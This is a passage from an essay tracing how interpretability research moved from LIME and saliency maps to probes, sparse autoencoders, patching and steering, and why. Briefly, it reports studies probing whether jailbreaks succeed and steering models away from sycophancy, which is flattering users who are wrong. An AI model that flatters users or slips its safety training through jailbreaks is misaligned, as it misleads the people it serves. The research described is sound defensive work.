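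At least 29 titles (35%) name a language model as the object of study, including three about models that also take images. The share of papers that study language models is higher, because many titles, including those of McKenzie and colleagues' paper on probes and Mueller's benchmark paper, don't mention the language models they concern. If every paper with an unclear model type were about language models, the share would be 88%.

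### Early and late programmes compared

The table includes only workshops whose calls for papers did not require a particular method. The WHI and actionable counts are based on titles, while the NIPS and BlackboxNLP counts are based on abstracts. A paper can appear in several method rows, and a zero means that we found no clear case. Steering has its own row because it does not fit any of the original twelve classes.

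| | WHI 2017–2018, titles | NIPS 2016, abstracts | Actionable 2025, titles | BlackboxNLP 2025, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 26 | 31 | 82 | 54 |
| Method: interpretable by design | 3 (12%) | 11 (35%) | 6 (7%) | 1 (2%) |
| Method: local surrogate | 2 (8%) | 3 (10%) | 0 | 1 (2%) |
| Method: feature attribution or saliency map | 3 (12%) | 6 (19%) | 3 (4%) | 4 (7%) |
| Method: probe | 0 | 1 (3%) | 4 (5%) | 9 (17%) |
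| Method: attention, patching or circuit | 0 | 0 | 3 (4%) | 6 (11%) |
| Method: sparse autoencoder | 0 | 0 | 8 (10%) | 4 (7%) |
| Method: steering | 0 | 0 | 11 (13%) | 11 (20%) |
| Method: other, none or unclear | 18 (69%) | 10 (32%) | 52 (63%) | 28 (52%) |
| Model: readable model or tree ensemble | 4 (15%) | 9 (29%) | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Model: image model | 4 (15%) | 2 (6%) | 9 (11%) | 1 (2%) |
| Model: recurrent network | 1 (4%) | 2 (6%) | 0 | 0 |
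| Model: transformer language model | 0 | 0 | 29 (35%) | 47 (87%) |
| Model: other, none or unclear | 17 (65%) | 18 (58%) | 43 (52%) | 6 (11%) |

WHI and the actionable workshop are the safest pair to compare, because both met at ICML and the evidence for both comes from titles. The share of papers on transformer language models rose from zero at WHI to at least a third at the actionable workshop. Mistakes in classifying the papers could not plausibly account for a difference that large, though it was partly inevitable because transformers were so new at the time of the early workshops.

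Much of the gap in the share of interpretable-by-design models, 35% at the NIPS workshop and 7% at the actionable workshop, may come from how closely the coder read the papers. WHI and the NIPS workshop had similar programmes, yet the share is 12% from WHI's titles and 35% from the NIPS abstracts. Judged by titles alone, the share fell from 12% to 7%, and a single WHI paper accounts for four percentage points. About five more titles from the actionable workshop might also qualify, which would raise its share to 13%. The 24 papers from WHI 2016, which the table leaves out, would probably raise the early share because so many were about rules and trees.

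The types of model in that row have changed more clearly than the row's size. In the early years, they were often rules or trees. At the actionable workshop, most were neural networks with a part that people can read, such as a layer of named concepts. None of the 82 titles mentions a rule list, a decision tree or a tree ensemble.

Methods that explain one prediction by scoring its inputs also seem to have become less common. Local surrogates, feature attributions and saliency maps together accounted for 5 of 26 papers at WHI and 3 of 82 at the actionable workshop. If the underlying share had been the same at both workshops, WHI would have had five or more of these eight papers by chance only about once in 50 times. The fall is probably real, although papers with vague titles could change the result.

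### Language researchers from 2018 to 2025

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop received 99 submissions, according to ACL's *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025), up from 91 the year before, but the programme was still about the size it had been in 2018. Of the 28 full papers in 2025, 13 (46%) refer to large language models in their titles. The share was 34% in 2024, 14% in 2023 and zero in 2018.

Methods changed less. At least eight of the 56 papers and abstracts in 2018 used probes, compared with nine of 54 in 2025. These counts exclude the four papers about the circuit competition, because its organisers chose the papers' subject.

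Researchers now ask different questions with probes than in 2018, when they usually looked for grammar. In 2025, Nathalie Maria Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, would work. They collected 10,800 attempts using 35 kinds of attack. The probes were accurate on the kinds of attack used in training but did poorly on others, which suggests that different attacks succeed in different ways. They then used the probes to change the model's activations. Non-linear probes changed its behaviour more, and more reliably, than linear ones, so a simple direction did not capture everything that affected that behaviour.

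Some papers combine several methods. In a full paper at BlackboxNLP, Ahmed Frikha and colleagues tried to stop language models from revealing memorised email addresses. They used probes to find the layers that held private information and a sparse autoencoder to separate out the relevant features, which they then removed or steered. In models fine-tuned on the Enron emails, this reduced the leakage rate from 5.15% to 0.0% while preserving more than 99.4% of the models' usefulness.

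At least seven of the 28 full papers still evaluate models only by their outputs, including one that tests whether language models reason consistently about obligation and permission. The organisers welcomed both this approach and the study of model internals, and named saliency and mechanistic interpretability among their topics. At this workshop, the most open of those whose papers can be counted, work on circuits and sparse autoencoders joined older kinds of research without replacing them.

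### Older methods on new models

Most of the older methods are still in use, and researchers have applied several of them to models that did not exist in 2018.

| Older method | Example from 2024–2025 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate | Choosing nearby inputs, BlackboxNLP | Large language models |
| Feature attribution | DeltaSHAP, actionable workshop | Patient-monitoring model, type not named in the title |
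| Feature attribution | Two ways to score words, BlackboxNLP | Transformers |
| Saliency map | A test of saliency maps, actionable workshop | Language models that take images |
| Concept bottleneck | A version that needs less data, actionable workshop | Image models |
| Other interpretable-by-design model | Networks built to explain themselves, actionable workshop | Diffusion models, which generate images |
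| Training-data attribution | Bayesian influence functions, actionable workshop | Not named in the title |

The first example returns to the problem of deciding what counts as "near" an input, which Laugel and colleagues raised at WHI in 2018. An abstract at BlackboxNLP reports that local explanations of large language models often fail to reflect what the model does, particularly for long texts. The proposed method uses a smaller model to choose the nearby inputs, which adds little computation. The study is preliminary, but it shows that the objection to LIME applies to language models too.

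Weiqiu You and colleagues studied two ways to score the words in a text. *Leave-one-out* deletes each word in turn and records how the output changes, so a text of 1,000 words needs 1,000 extra runs. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* is much faster because it passes the output's score back through the network once, dividing it among the inputs. The researchers proved that a recent version for transformers can score the same words differently in two networks that compute the same function. They also found that its results came closer to leave-one-out when the backward pass ignored the attention weights and followed only the values those weights multiply. This is another reason to be careful about treating attention as an explanation.

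Lina Conti and colleagues used feature attribution to find which parts of a recording made a speech translation system choose one grammatical gender over the other. This was a narrower question than the one Krug and Stober had asked about a speech recogniser in 2018. Comparing two possible outputs makes the explanation easier to check, because a researcher can see whether the highlighted sounds are relevant to the choice between them.

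Another BlackboxNLP abstract compared six explanation methods on DistilRoBERTa, a small transformer, trained to detect psychological manipulation in film dialogue. Attention and integrated gradients agreed most, with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.94 (identical patterns score 1), though two methods can agree and both be wrong. The agreement seems to conflict with Jain and Wallace's finding that attention often correlated poorly with gradients, but cosine similarity is a lenient measure when all the scores are positive. For example, the scores (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) rank three words in opposite orders but still have a similarity of 0.71.

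One paper at the actionable workshop is about algorithmic recourse, which tells people what they could change to get a different decision. The rejected loan applicant, for example, might be told to pay off one debt. Two other papers are about recommender systems, a subject also covered at WHI in 2016. A few authors still use LIME itself. One paper at the Human-Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Workshop (2024), held at a data-mining conference, uses it to explain how a robot plans its path.

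Older models also still appear. Chinese requires a classifier, a kind of measure word, between a number and a noun. Ziqi Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could choose the right one and found that BERT did better than newer large language models, even after the newer models had extra training on the task. BERT has an advantage because it can use the noun that comes after the missing classifier.

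### Steering and the 2026 workshop

Steering is the largest new category in the broad programmes, and its results vary widely. Two abstracts at BlackboxNLP 2025 describe ways to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. One reports that adjusting sparse features separately for each question reduced sycophantic answers from 63% to 39%. The other reports that shifting activations along a fixed direction in several layers reduced how often the model gave in to a false challenge from 78.0% to 0.0%. The two used different tests, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. A model that never accepted a correction would also score 0% on the second test, so a fair test needs cases in which the user is right.

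Suchun Xie and colleagues had much less success with a related method. They changed the activity of neurons associated with particular languages to stop models from replying in the wrong language, which reduced unwanted output by only 0.83% on average. Words in the right language became more likely, but often not enough to become the model's first choice. Performance improved by only 0.1%, and Xie and colleagues attributed this small gain to the change also affecting the reply's meaning.

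Researchers are already questioning steering, as they questioned saliency maps in 2018. At least four of the 17 titles on steering at the interventions and actionable workshops are about comparing or evaluating existing methods.

A full count would also require searching the early programmes for steering under other names. Giulianelli and colleagues' paper at the first BlackboxNLP is one example, so the practice is older than the table suggests, although its popularity is recent.

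Practical uses remained a central concern in 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of that year's ICML mechanistic interpretability workshop to encourage debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". Roughly, pragmatic approaches use model internals for practical tasks, while ambitious ones try to understand networks completely. The workshop's call for papers, in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), invited applications and evaluations as well as new methods and theory.

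## Model access and software as explanations

Researchers at these workshops turned to language models, and some of them took up patching, sparse autoencoders and steering. This might be because companies and research groups released the weights of language models, and programmers wrote free software for working on a model's internals.

### Three tests of a cause

A proposed cause must come before the change it is supposed to explain, and it should have more effect where there is more of it. For example, if open weights drove the change, methods that need weights or activations should have grown faster than methods that need only queries. The cause should also explain why some workshops did not change, because a development that reached every researcher at once cannot alone explain why only some changed what they did.

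Changes in models and changes in methods need to be tested separately because they happened at different times. Authors at BlackboxNLP had mostly moved away from recurrent networks by 2020 and later turned to large language models, but about as many of them used probes in 2025 as in 2018. Sparse autoencoders and research on circuits in language models reached workshops only around 2023.

### Open weights

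Researchers usually took up a new open model within a year or so.

| Model | Weights released | Early use in interpretability research |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | October 2018 | Named in 2 of 28 BlackboxNLP titles in 2019 and 8 of 32 in 2020 |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias, 2020 |
| Pythia (EleutherAI, a non-profit research group) | 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues' sparse autoencoders, 2023 |
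| Llama and Llama 2 (Meta) | 2023 | Llama 2 in BlackboxNLP abstracts, 2024 |
| Gemma and Gemma 2 (Google) | 2024 | Gemma 2 in BlackboxNLP abstracts, 2024 |

The *logit lens* also appeared soon after GPT-2. A language model normally converts only its last layer's activations into scores for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which shows how the model's guess develops. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) traces the technique to a 2020 blog post about GPT-2. Two papers at BlackboxNLP in 2025 still used or extended it.

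The timing therefore fits the change in models. It is harder to tell how much of the effect came from the open weights, because BERT was also much better than its predecessors and researchers might have switched to it for that reason alone.

BlackboxNLP's 2025 list shows which models researchers were using by the end of the period, though only 12 of its 58 abstracts name a released model. The table includes the four papers about the circuit competition, and some papers appear in more than one row.

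| Model named in the abstract | Papers | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| BERT or DistilRoBERTa | 2 | Open |
| GPT-2 | 2 | Open |
| T5, an older Google transformer | 1 | Open |
| Llama 2 | 1 | Open |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | Open |
| Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 3 | Open |
| Mamba, CODI or Stable Diffusion | 3 | Open |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 | 2 | Closed |
| None | 46 | Unknown |

Both papers that name a closed model use only its outputs, because nobody outside OpenAI can patch GPT-5's activations. The sample is too small to rank the open models, but GPT-2 and BERT were still in use six or seven years after their release. Other workshops had papers on much larger models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama that McKenzie and colleagues probed.

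### Why access does not explain the timing

Open weights were available long before the methods changed. Anyone could download a trained image classifier by 2016, but Olah and colleagues did not publish their work on circuits in one until 2020. At the 2025 vision workshop, one paper applied a sparse autoencoder to InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier that had been available for about a decade before anyone had this method to try on it.

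Language researchers also had access early. Those at the first BlackboxNLP could train their own recurrent networks and overwrite the activations, as Giulianelli and colleagues did. BERT and GPT-2 were both open by the end of 2019, but researchers did little of this work for years, and ICML had no mechanistic workshop until 2024.

Newer open models made some new studies possible, but most research on model internals did not need such capable models. Studying jailbreaks, for example, requires a model with safety training, which neither BERT nor GPT-2 had, so nobody in 2018 could have probed for jailbreaks as Kirch and colleagues did in 2025.

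*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight transformers and noted the largest model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. In 2019–2020, the median open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the surveyed papers, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

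The survey shows that most researchers did not move to the most capable open models when they could. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering difficulties held researchers back, and they built a service to remove them. Neel Nanda, who created the software library TransformerLens, writes on its website that many important problems can be solved with a small model in an online notebook. If he is right, GPT-2, available since 2019, was enough for much of this work. The survey cannot show whether open weights drew researchers away from other kinds of model, because it left out papers that used only closed, custom or non-transformer models.

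Model access is also a weak explanation on the third test. In December 2023, NeurIPS hosted two workshops, ATTRIB and XAI in Action, on consecutive days. Researchers at both could download the same weights, but ATTRIB had papers on circuits and sparse autoencoders, while the call for XAI in Action named older attribution methods. People in applied fields such as health and law often need to explain a model built for one task, so an open language model would have been less useful to them. The comparison is rough because it sets one workshop's papers against another's call, but it suggests that the choice of method depended more on what researchers wanted to explain than on which weights they could get.

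### One patching experiment, with and without a library

A software library is a collection of ready-made code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show what a library saves by writing the same patching experiment on Llama-3.1-8B twice. The model normally completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". The experiment copies the activations at the end of "Colosseum" in a similar sentence into the same layer at the end of "Louvre", which changes the model's answer to "Rome".

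The first version uses only PyTorch (a standard package for building neural networks) and a common package for loading models. The researcher has to write a separate function, called a hook, that overwrites the activations. She attaches the hook to the chosen layer, runs the model, and then detaches the hook so that it doesn't alter later runs. The second version uses nnsight, the library that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues developed. The researcher marks a block of code as an experiment and writes the swap inside it as an ordinary line. The table counts non-blank lines of code.

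| Part of the experiment | PyTorch hooks | nnsight |
|---|---|---|
| Load the model | 5 | 3 |
| Write the two sentences and mark the words to swap | 5 | 5 |
| Swap the activations and run the model | 7 | 4 |
| Print the answer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 15 |

Five lines of code is a small saving that a competent programmer could do without. The saving grows when an experiment covers many parts of a model, because each part needs its own hook in plain PyTorch. Beginners also have less to learn.

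The libraries save programming time rather than computing time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four of them patching Llama-3.1-8B on a batch of 32 sentences from the indirect-object task, and each took about a third of a second. TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model, while the others took between 4.5 and 6 seconds.

### What the other tools save

TransformerLens is the oldest tool considered here. Its entry on ecosyste.ms, an index of free software, dates its code to 26 August 2022. The example on its PyPI page loads GPT-2 small, runs a text and saves the activations in three lines. The library was designed for GPT-style language models, which may have steered newcomers towards them. It supported more than 50 models according to an earlier description on ecosyste.ms, and the current version supports over 9,000.

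Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, complain that researchers often wrote code for a single project, which made it hard to extend or share, citing the code for the indirect-object circuit as an example. Their library stores an experiment's settings in a file that other people can reuse. With about 20 lines of code, they used it to reproduce a well-known study of where GPT-2 XL stores facts. The code adds noise to the words "The Space Needle", then restores the original activations one place at a time to see which bring back the answer "Seattle". It does this at 48 layers and seven positions in the sentence, for three kinds of activation, for a total of 1,008 runs.

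pyvene also works on recurrent networks. This takes extra care because a recurrent network uses the same component again for each word, so an ordinary hook would change the activations every time. The library keeps count and makes the change only at the chosen word.

Wu and colleagues also used pyvene to compare a probe with an intervention. They looked for the place where Pythia-6.9B stores the gender of a name in sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". A linear probe reached 100% accuracy almost everywhere in the network, but interventions changed the pronoun at far fewer places. Geiger and colleagues had found a similar gap in BERT in 2020. A library that supports both methods makes it easier to check a probe's result before publishing it.

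A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory, far more than one graphics processor holds. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the service behind nnsight, keeps large models running on shared computers. A researcher writes the experiment on a laptop and changes one setting to send it to NDIF. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, for models of 3 billion parameters or more, this was faster than loading and running the model on a separate machine. Researchers can't use NDIF to study closed models unless the models' owners agree to take part.

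Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up a sparse autoencoder's features without running the model. Its developers announced it in March 2024, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). With circuit-tracer, presented at BlackboxNLP in 2025, researchers can find circuits made of features, draw them and test them by intervention. They previously had to combine several libraries to do this. The developers of circuit-tracer tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters and connected it to Neuronpedia.

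### Released sparse autoencoders

Releasing trained autoencoders saves other researchers more than releasing code does, because training them takes so much computation. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind released more than 400 autoencoders for Gemma 2, covering every layer of the two smaller models and a few layers of the largest. Training them took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 million gigabytes of activations. They say that these computing and storage requirements limit research outside industry. Probing and steering take much less computation.

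Many universities could train a single autoencoder. One training step for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's chips and processed 4,096 sets of activations. At that speed, training on the usual 8 billion sets would take about a day, not counting the time to collect them. Most of the expense comes from training autoencoders for every layer, which researchers need to trace a circuit through the whole model.

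Gemma Scope came out in August 2024, a month after the ICML mechanistic workshop, which already had work on autoencoders. Its release therefore cannot explain why researchers took up the method, but it may have helped them continue. *Group-SAE* (2024) lists Gemma Scope among BlackboxNLP's papers for that year. Google released a second set of autoencoders in 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

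Gemma Scope does not appear to have driven the growth in 2025. If it had, most of the new papers should be about Gemma 2, but only one of the autoencoder abstracts at BlackboxNLP that year names that model. In that paper, a study of leaked email addresses, Frikha and colleagues evidently used autoencoders from elsewhere, because theirs keep a fixed number of the strongest features, while Gemma Scope's set a threshold for each feature. They also studied Llama 2, which Gemma Scope doesn't cover. At other workshops that year, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to image generators, medical scans and InceptionV1, where autoencoders for Gemma would have been no use.

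### Whether software came first

In their list of discussion topics, the organisers of ICML's 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop called introductory materials, coding tutorials and easy-to-use packages "a significant contributor to the rapid growth of the field". They named TransformerLens and nnsight as examples and planned a hands-on session with TransformerLens.

The organisers were in a good position to know, but they were not neutral. They included Nanda, who created TransformerLens, and Atticus Geiger, a co-author of pyvene. They also gave no figures. Their claim is about growth, and a field can attract more people without changing its methods.

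Most of the tools came too late to have caused that workshop. pyvene's paper and Neuronpedia's announcement came only about two months before the submission deadline, and Gemma Scope and circuit-tracer came later. TransformerLens was early enough, as was nnsight, which existed by 2023. But Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had each published patching studies in 2020, before either library existed.

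Software is a better explanation than open weights on the other two tests. Patching and circuit analysis, which are awkward to program, grew, while probing, which needs little special software, kept about the same share at BlackboxNLP. TransformerLens was not suited to tabular data such as patient records, which would explain why applied workshops kept asking for LIME and SHAP. However, patching and circuit analysis were also newer than probing, and new methods often grow faster whatever software is available, so their growth may not be due to software.

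Nanda's account suggests that researchers wanted better tools before those tools existed. He worked on interpretability at Anthropic, which had an internal tool called Garcon. After leaving to do independent research, he found the free software so frustrating that he wrote TransformerLens, modelling its main features on Garcon. Wu and colleagues say they wrote pyvene because researchers needed to run more complex experiments on larger models. In both cases the developers were already doing the research, or knew people who were. The tools may still have sped up the change by bringing in other researchers.

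Older methods had convenient software too. LIME and SHAP came with free packages, and in 2019 PyTorch's developers released Captum, a library that includes integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. These methods still made up a smaller share of the papers at the actionable workshop in 2025 than at WHI in 2017–2018, so good software was not enough to keep a method popular at workshops.

Software may even have reduced the number of workshop papers about a method. Once a package makes SHAP routine, a hospital analyst can use it and publish the result in a medical journal, which a count of workshop papers would not include. Use of such methods could therefore have risen greatly while the number of workshop papers fell.

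Some workshop papers are also about the software itself. ICML's call for papers invited free software, models and tutorials as well as research findings, and one accepted paper presented Penzai, a toolkit for inspecting and editing models. BlackboxNLP included a full paper on circuit-tracer. Papers about tools therefore account for some of the increase in papers on model internals, and a full count should separate them from papers that use the tools to study a model.

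### Usage figures

The available figures for TransformerLens are evidence that people use it, but not that it caused any change. In May 2024 it had 954 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, according to ecosyste.ms. Snyk's *transformer-lens* (2024) gives 1,418 in late September, an increase of almost half in four months. The ICML workshop fell in the middle of that period, so the workshop may have publicized the library as much as it relied on it. DepScope's *transformer_lens* (2026) records 19,775 downloads a week in April 2026, but this is too late to explain the earlier growth, and automated reinstalls can inflate such counts.

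A better test would use the 93 papers from ICML 2024. Many authors publish their code, and a researcher could check which libraries each paper used and when its authors first worked on model internals. If most had started before August 2022 with their own code, TransformerLens mainly made existing work easier. The organisers' claim would look much stronger if most had started later and used the library from the beginning, although some newcomers might have joined for other reasons and used the best tool they found.

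## Funding, newcomers and new research questions as explanations

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens because he was already doing this research and found the free tools frustrating. Software therefore doesn't explain who paid for such work, where the researchers came from or why they wanted to study a network's internals. Funding, newcomers and new research questions could each have changed the workshops, as could a general move towards language models across machine learning.

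### What DARPA paid for

On 10 August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, asked for proposals on explainable AI. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) describes the intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions and needs to know the reasons for them. One example is an intelligence analyst who wants to know why an algorithm flagged some activity. DARPA gave three examples of strategies that proposers could follow:

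- change neural networks so that they learn features people can understand;
- train models that people can read, such as rule lists;
- treat an existing model as a black box and fit a simpler model to its behaviour.

For the last strategy, DARPA cited Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME. The strategies were largely the methods that researchers had presented at the first WHI seven weeks earlier, so DARPA was backing an existing line of research.

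The sums were large. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists $11.1 million for fiscal year 2017. The 2019 exhibit lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request of $26.1 million for 2020. Daigle (2017), in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, reported that one team's four-year contract was worth close to $8 million.

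This money had no visible effect on the size of WHI, which accepted fewer papers in 2018 than in 2016. Some of it paid for work that would rarely appear at a machine-learning workshop, such as interfaces for questioning a system and research on the psychology of explanation. The funding programme was due to end in 2021. Its end might have contributed to the later fall in the share of papers on surrogates and feature attributions, but too few workshop programmes from 2019 to 2023 have been counted to tell when that fall began.

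### Later grants

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have given millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability. They name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but do not say how much each gave.

Open Philanthropy announced about $1.1 million for David Bau's research on language models in *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* (2024). In *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023), it announced a smaller grant for Sam Marks to work in Bau's laboratory. The table adds three others.

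| Funder | Recipient | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | David Bau, Northeastern University | $562,128 over two years | November 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | Sam Marks, Northeastern University | $116,072 | September 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | David Bau, Northeastern University | $1,095,017 over two years | 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy | Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, Harvard University | $1,000,000 over two years | Not given |
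| Open Philanthropy | Neel Nanda, independent research | $70,000 | Not given |

These five grants come to about $2.8 million, roughly a third of DARPA's contract with a single team. DARPA's budget for the programme's first three years was $47.4 million, about 17 times the total of the five grants. This comparison understates the later funding, because the table leaves out the other two charities and an earlier grant to Bau. Still, these figures give no reason to think that the newer methods won because they attracted more outside money.

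Companies may have spent far more than any of the charities. Chris Olah did his circuits research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and Google DeepMind paid for the large amount of computation behind Gemma Scope. The grant pages don't include this spending.

Open Philanthropy first supported Bau in April 2022, after Vig et al. and Geiger et al. had published their patching studies and Olah's group had published its work on circuits. The grants came too late to start this research, but they could have helped it reach workshops, where the first clear papers on sparse autoencoders and on circuits in language models appeared in December 2023.

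The change from old to new methods does not correspond neatly to a change from public to private funding. The organisers of the 2025 vision workshop requested funding on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, and their request mentions that one of them held a US Department of Energy fellowship. A better test would be to record which funders authors thank at the end of their workshop papers and compare these by method and year. Company employees would be hard to include, since they often have no grant to acknowledge.

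### What $1,500 bought the vision workshop

Manifund gives experts known as regrantors, including Nanda, their own budgets, of at least $100,000 each according to *Manifund 2025 Regrants* (2025). Manifund's page *Neel Nanda* lists grants of $1,500 each to the vision workshop and to the actionable workshop at ICML.

In a comment on the vision workshop's funding request, Nanda wrote that the event would "happen regardless" and that his money was for extras such as dinners. The grant therefore can't account for any of the 11 papers in the workshop's proceedings. He had suggested that the organisers apply, because workshops at big conferences introduce junior researchers to senior ones and can lead to collaborations. If he is right, the effect would show up in later papers.

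Some of his other grants paid for research directly. He gave $70,000 to three projects on sparse autoencoders, including $55,000 for four to six months of independent work on improving them. A grant of that size could determine what a researcher without a university post or a company salary worked on for half a year. He also gave $13,000 to TransformerLens. But his largest grant, $200,000, went to Forethought, a research organisation outside interpretability.

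### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Many people these funders supported describe their work as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use the word in four ways. The last three columns of the table apply these definitions to one well-known patching study, one imaginary paper and LIME.

| Meaning | What it covers | Vig and colleagues' patching study, 2020 | Paper by a member of the mechanistic community that only describes SAE features | LIME |
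|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Yes | No | No |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic community | No | Yes | No |
| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A causal mechanism, in the narrow technical sense, is a rule by which some parts of the network determine others. Induction heads, which complete repeated phrases, are an example. Some researchers want to narrow the meaning further, to explanations that cover the whole path from input to output. Induction heads would then no longer count, because they are only one step on that path.

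Under the narrow cultural meaning, whether a paper is mechanistic depends on who wrote it. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers this way in their history, by how the lead authors entered the field. Counting "mechanistic" papers in this sense would measure the growth of a community, even if its members used the same methods as everyone else.

In his 2022 guide to the field, Nanda gave no strict technical definition of mechanistic work, but said it "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that he counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded a 2022 study that used it to study where GPT-2 XL stores facts. He also credited that study with the technique, which Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had used two years earlier.

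### How two communities came to study the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the split as a historical accident. Language researchers had been analysing neural networks since at least 2016. Olah's group began with image classifiers, where looking for circuits was new, and turned to language models in 2021. Its aims and methods then continued work that language researchers were already doing, but the two groups had little contact.

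Many who joined the mechanistic interpretability community came from outside natural language processing (NLP), and some from outside machine learning altogether. They were often drawn by the argument that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed.

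When newcomers began publishing at conferences, language researchers complained that they ignored earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, said that one paper did not engage with about five years of research on its subject. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the language-processing side of this dispute, and Wiegreffe had co-written one of the papers on attention as explanation. But they consulted Olah and Nanda, and they credit the newcomers with advances. Earlier researchers had described what individual attention heads do, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads act together. They also credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular.

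Some newcomers stayed away from academic venues because they feared that publishing their findings would help others build more dangerous systems, though others in the community argued for closer contact with academics. ACL's preprint policy, since dropped, had also discouraged submissions. The newcomers may have taken language researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. In 2023 BlackboxNLP's organisers invited mechanistic researchers to a panel, where Nanda conceded that his community had tried to publish at conferences but not at specialised language venues.

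Mechanistic researchers preferred machine-learning conferences and set up their own workshops, which helps to explain which workshops changed most. As a result, ICML gained a large new programme while BlackboxNLP stayed about the same size. Open weights and free software can't explain this difference, because they were available to both groups.

The term then spread beyond the community. Students asked to work on mechanistic interpretability, and funders supported it. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, said in 2024 that people about to start a PhD were most excited about it. Language researchers therefore had good reasons to use the name for what they already did, so use of the name probably grew faster than use of the methods.

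### MATS

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors, was a common way into the mechanistic community. Saphra and Wiegreffe say it has been a key entry point since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. In summer 2024, MATS supported about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, with a ten-week research period in Berkeley.

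The cohort worked on interpretability as well as tests of dangerous capabilities and AI policy. Its papers include three on sparse autoencoders: a new way to train them, a test of how well they can remove a concept from a classifier, and a theory that treats them as a form of data compression. Another paper found that a recurrent network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban plans its moves about 50 steps ahead.

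Some of these scholars were not new to the field. Can Rager, who worked on the concept-removal test, had co-authored the attribution-patching paper at ATTRIB in December 2023. His co-author Adam Karvonen also led the board-game study at ICML's mechanistic workshop in July 2024. A list of MATS papers can't show how many people the programme brought into interpretability, because the list does not separate beginners from researchers who already had workshop papers.

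MATS is also hard to separate from the other possible causes. One scholar from that summer co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools, and Nanda later gave $6,800 to its projects. He also paid $16,047 for four MATS scholars' computing. Nanda has also built software, supervised MATS scholars and organised workshops, so a newcomer who learned TransformerLens at MATS and then submitted a paper to his workshop would fit three explanations at once.

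### From one decision to the whole network

At the first WHI, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that a coming European Union law would give people a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants this kind of explanation. DARPA's programme had a similar aim. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) lists questions a user might ask a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?"

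Olah's group asked how a network's weights carry out its computation. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared this work to a programmer reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Their explanation of an induction head describes what the model does with any repeated phrase, and would not help someone contest a single decision.

The most useful method depends on the question. SHAP scores might satisfy the loan applicant, but they would be less useful to a researcher who worries that a model will behave dangerously in an untested situation, because they only explain answers the model has already given. The people who joined interpretability because of such worries had a reason to study models' internals that a hospital analyst lacked. This also fits the contrast between two workshops at NeurIPS in December 2023, ATTRIB and the more applied XAI in Action.

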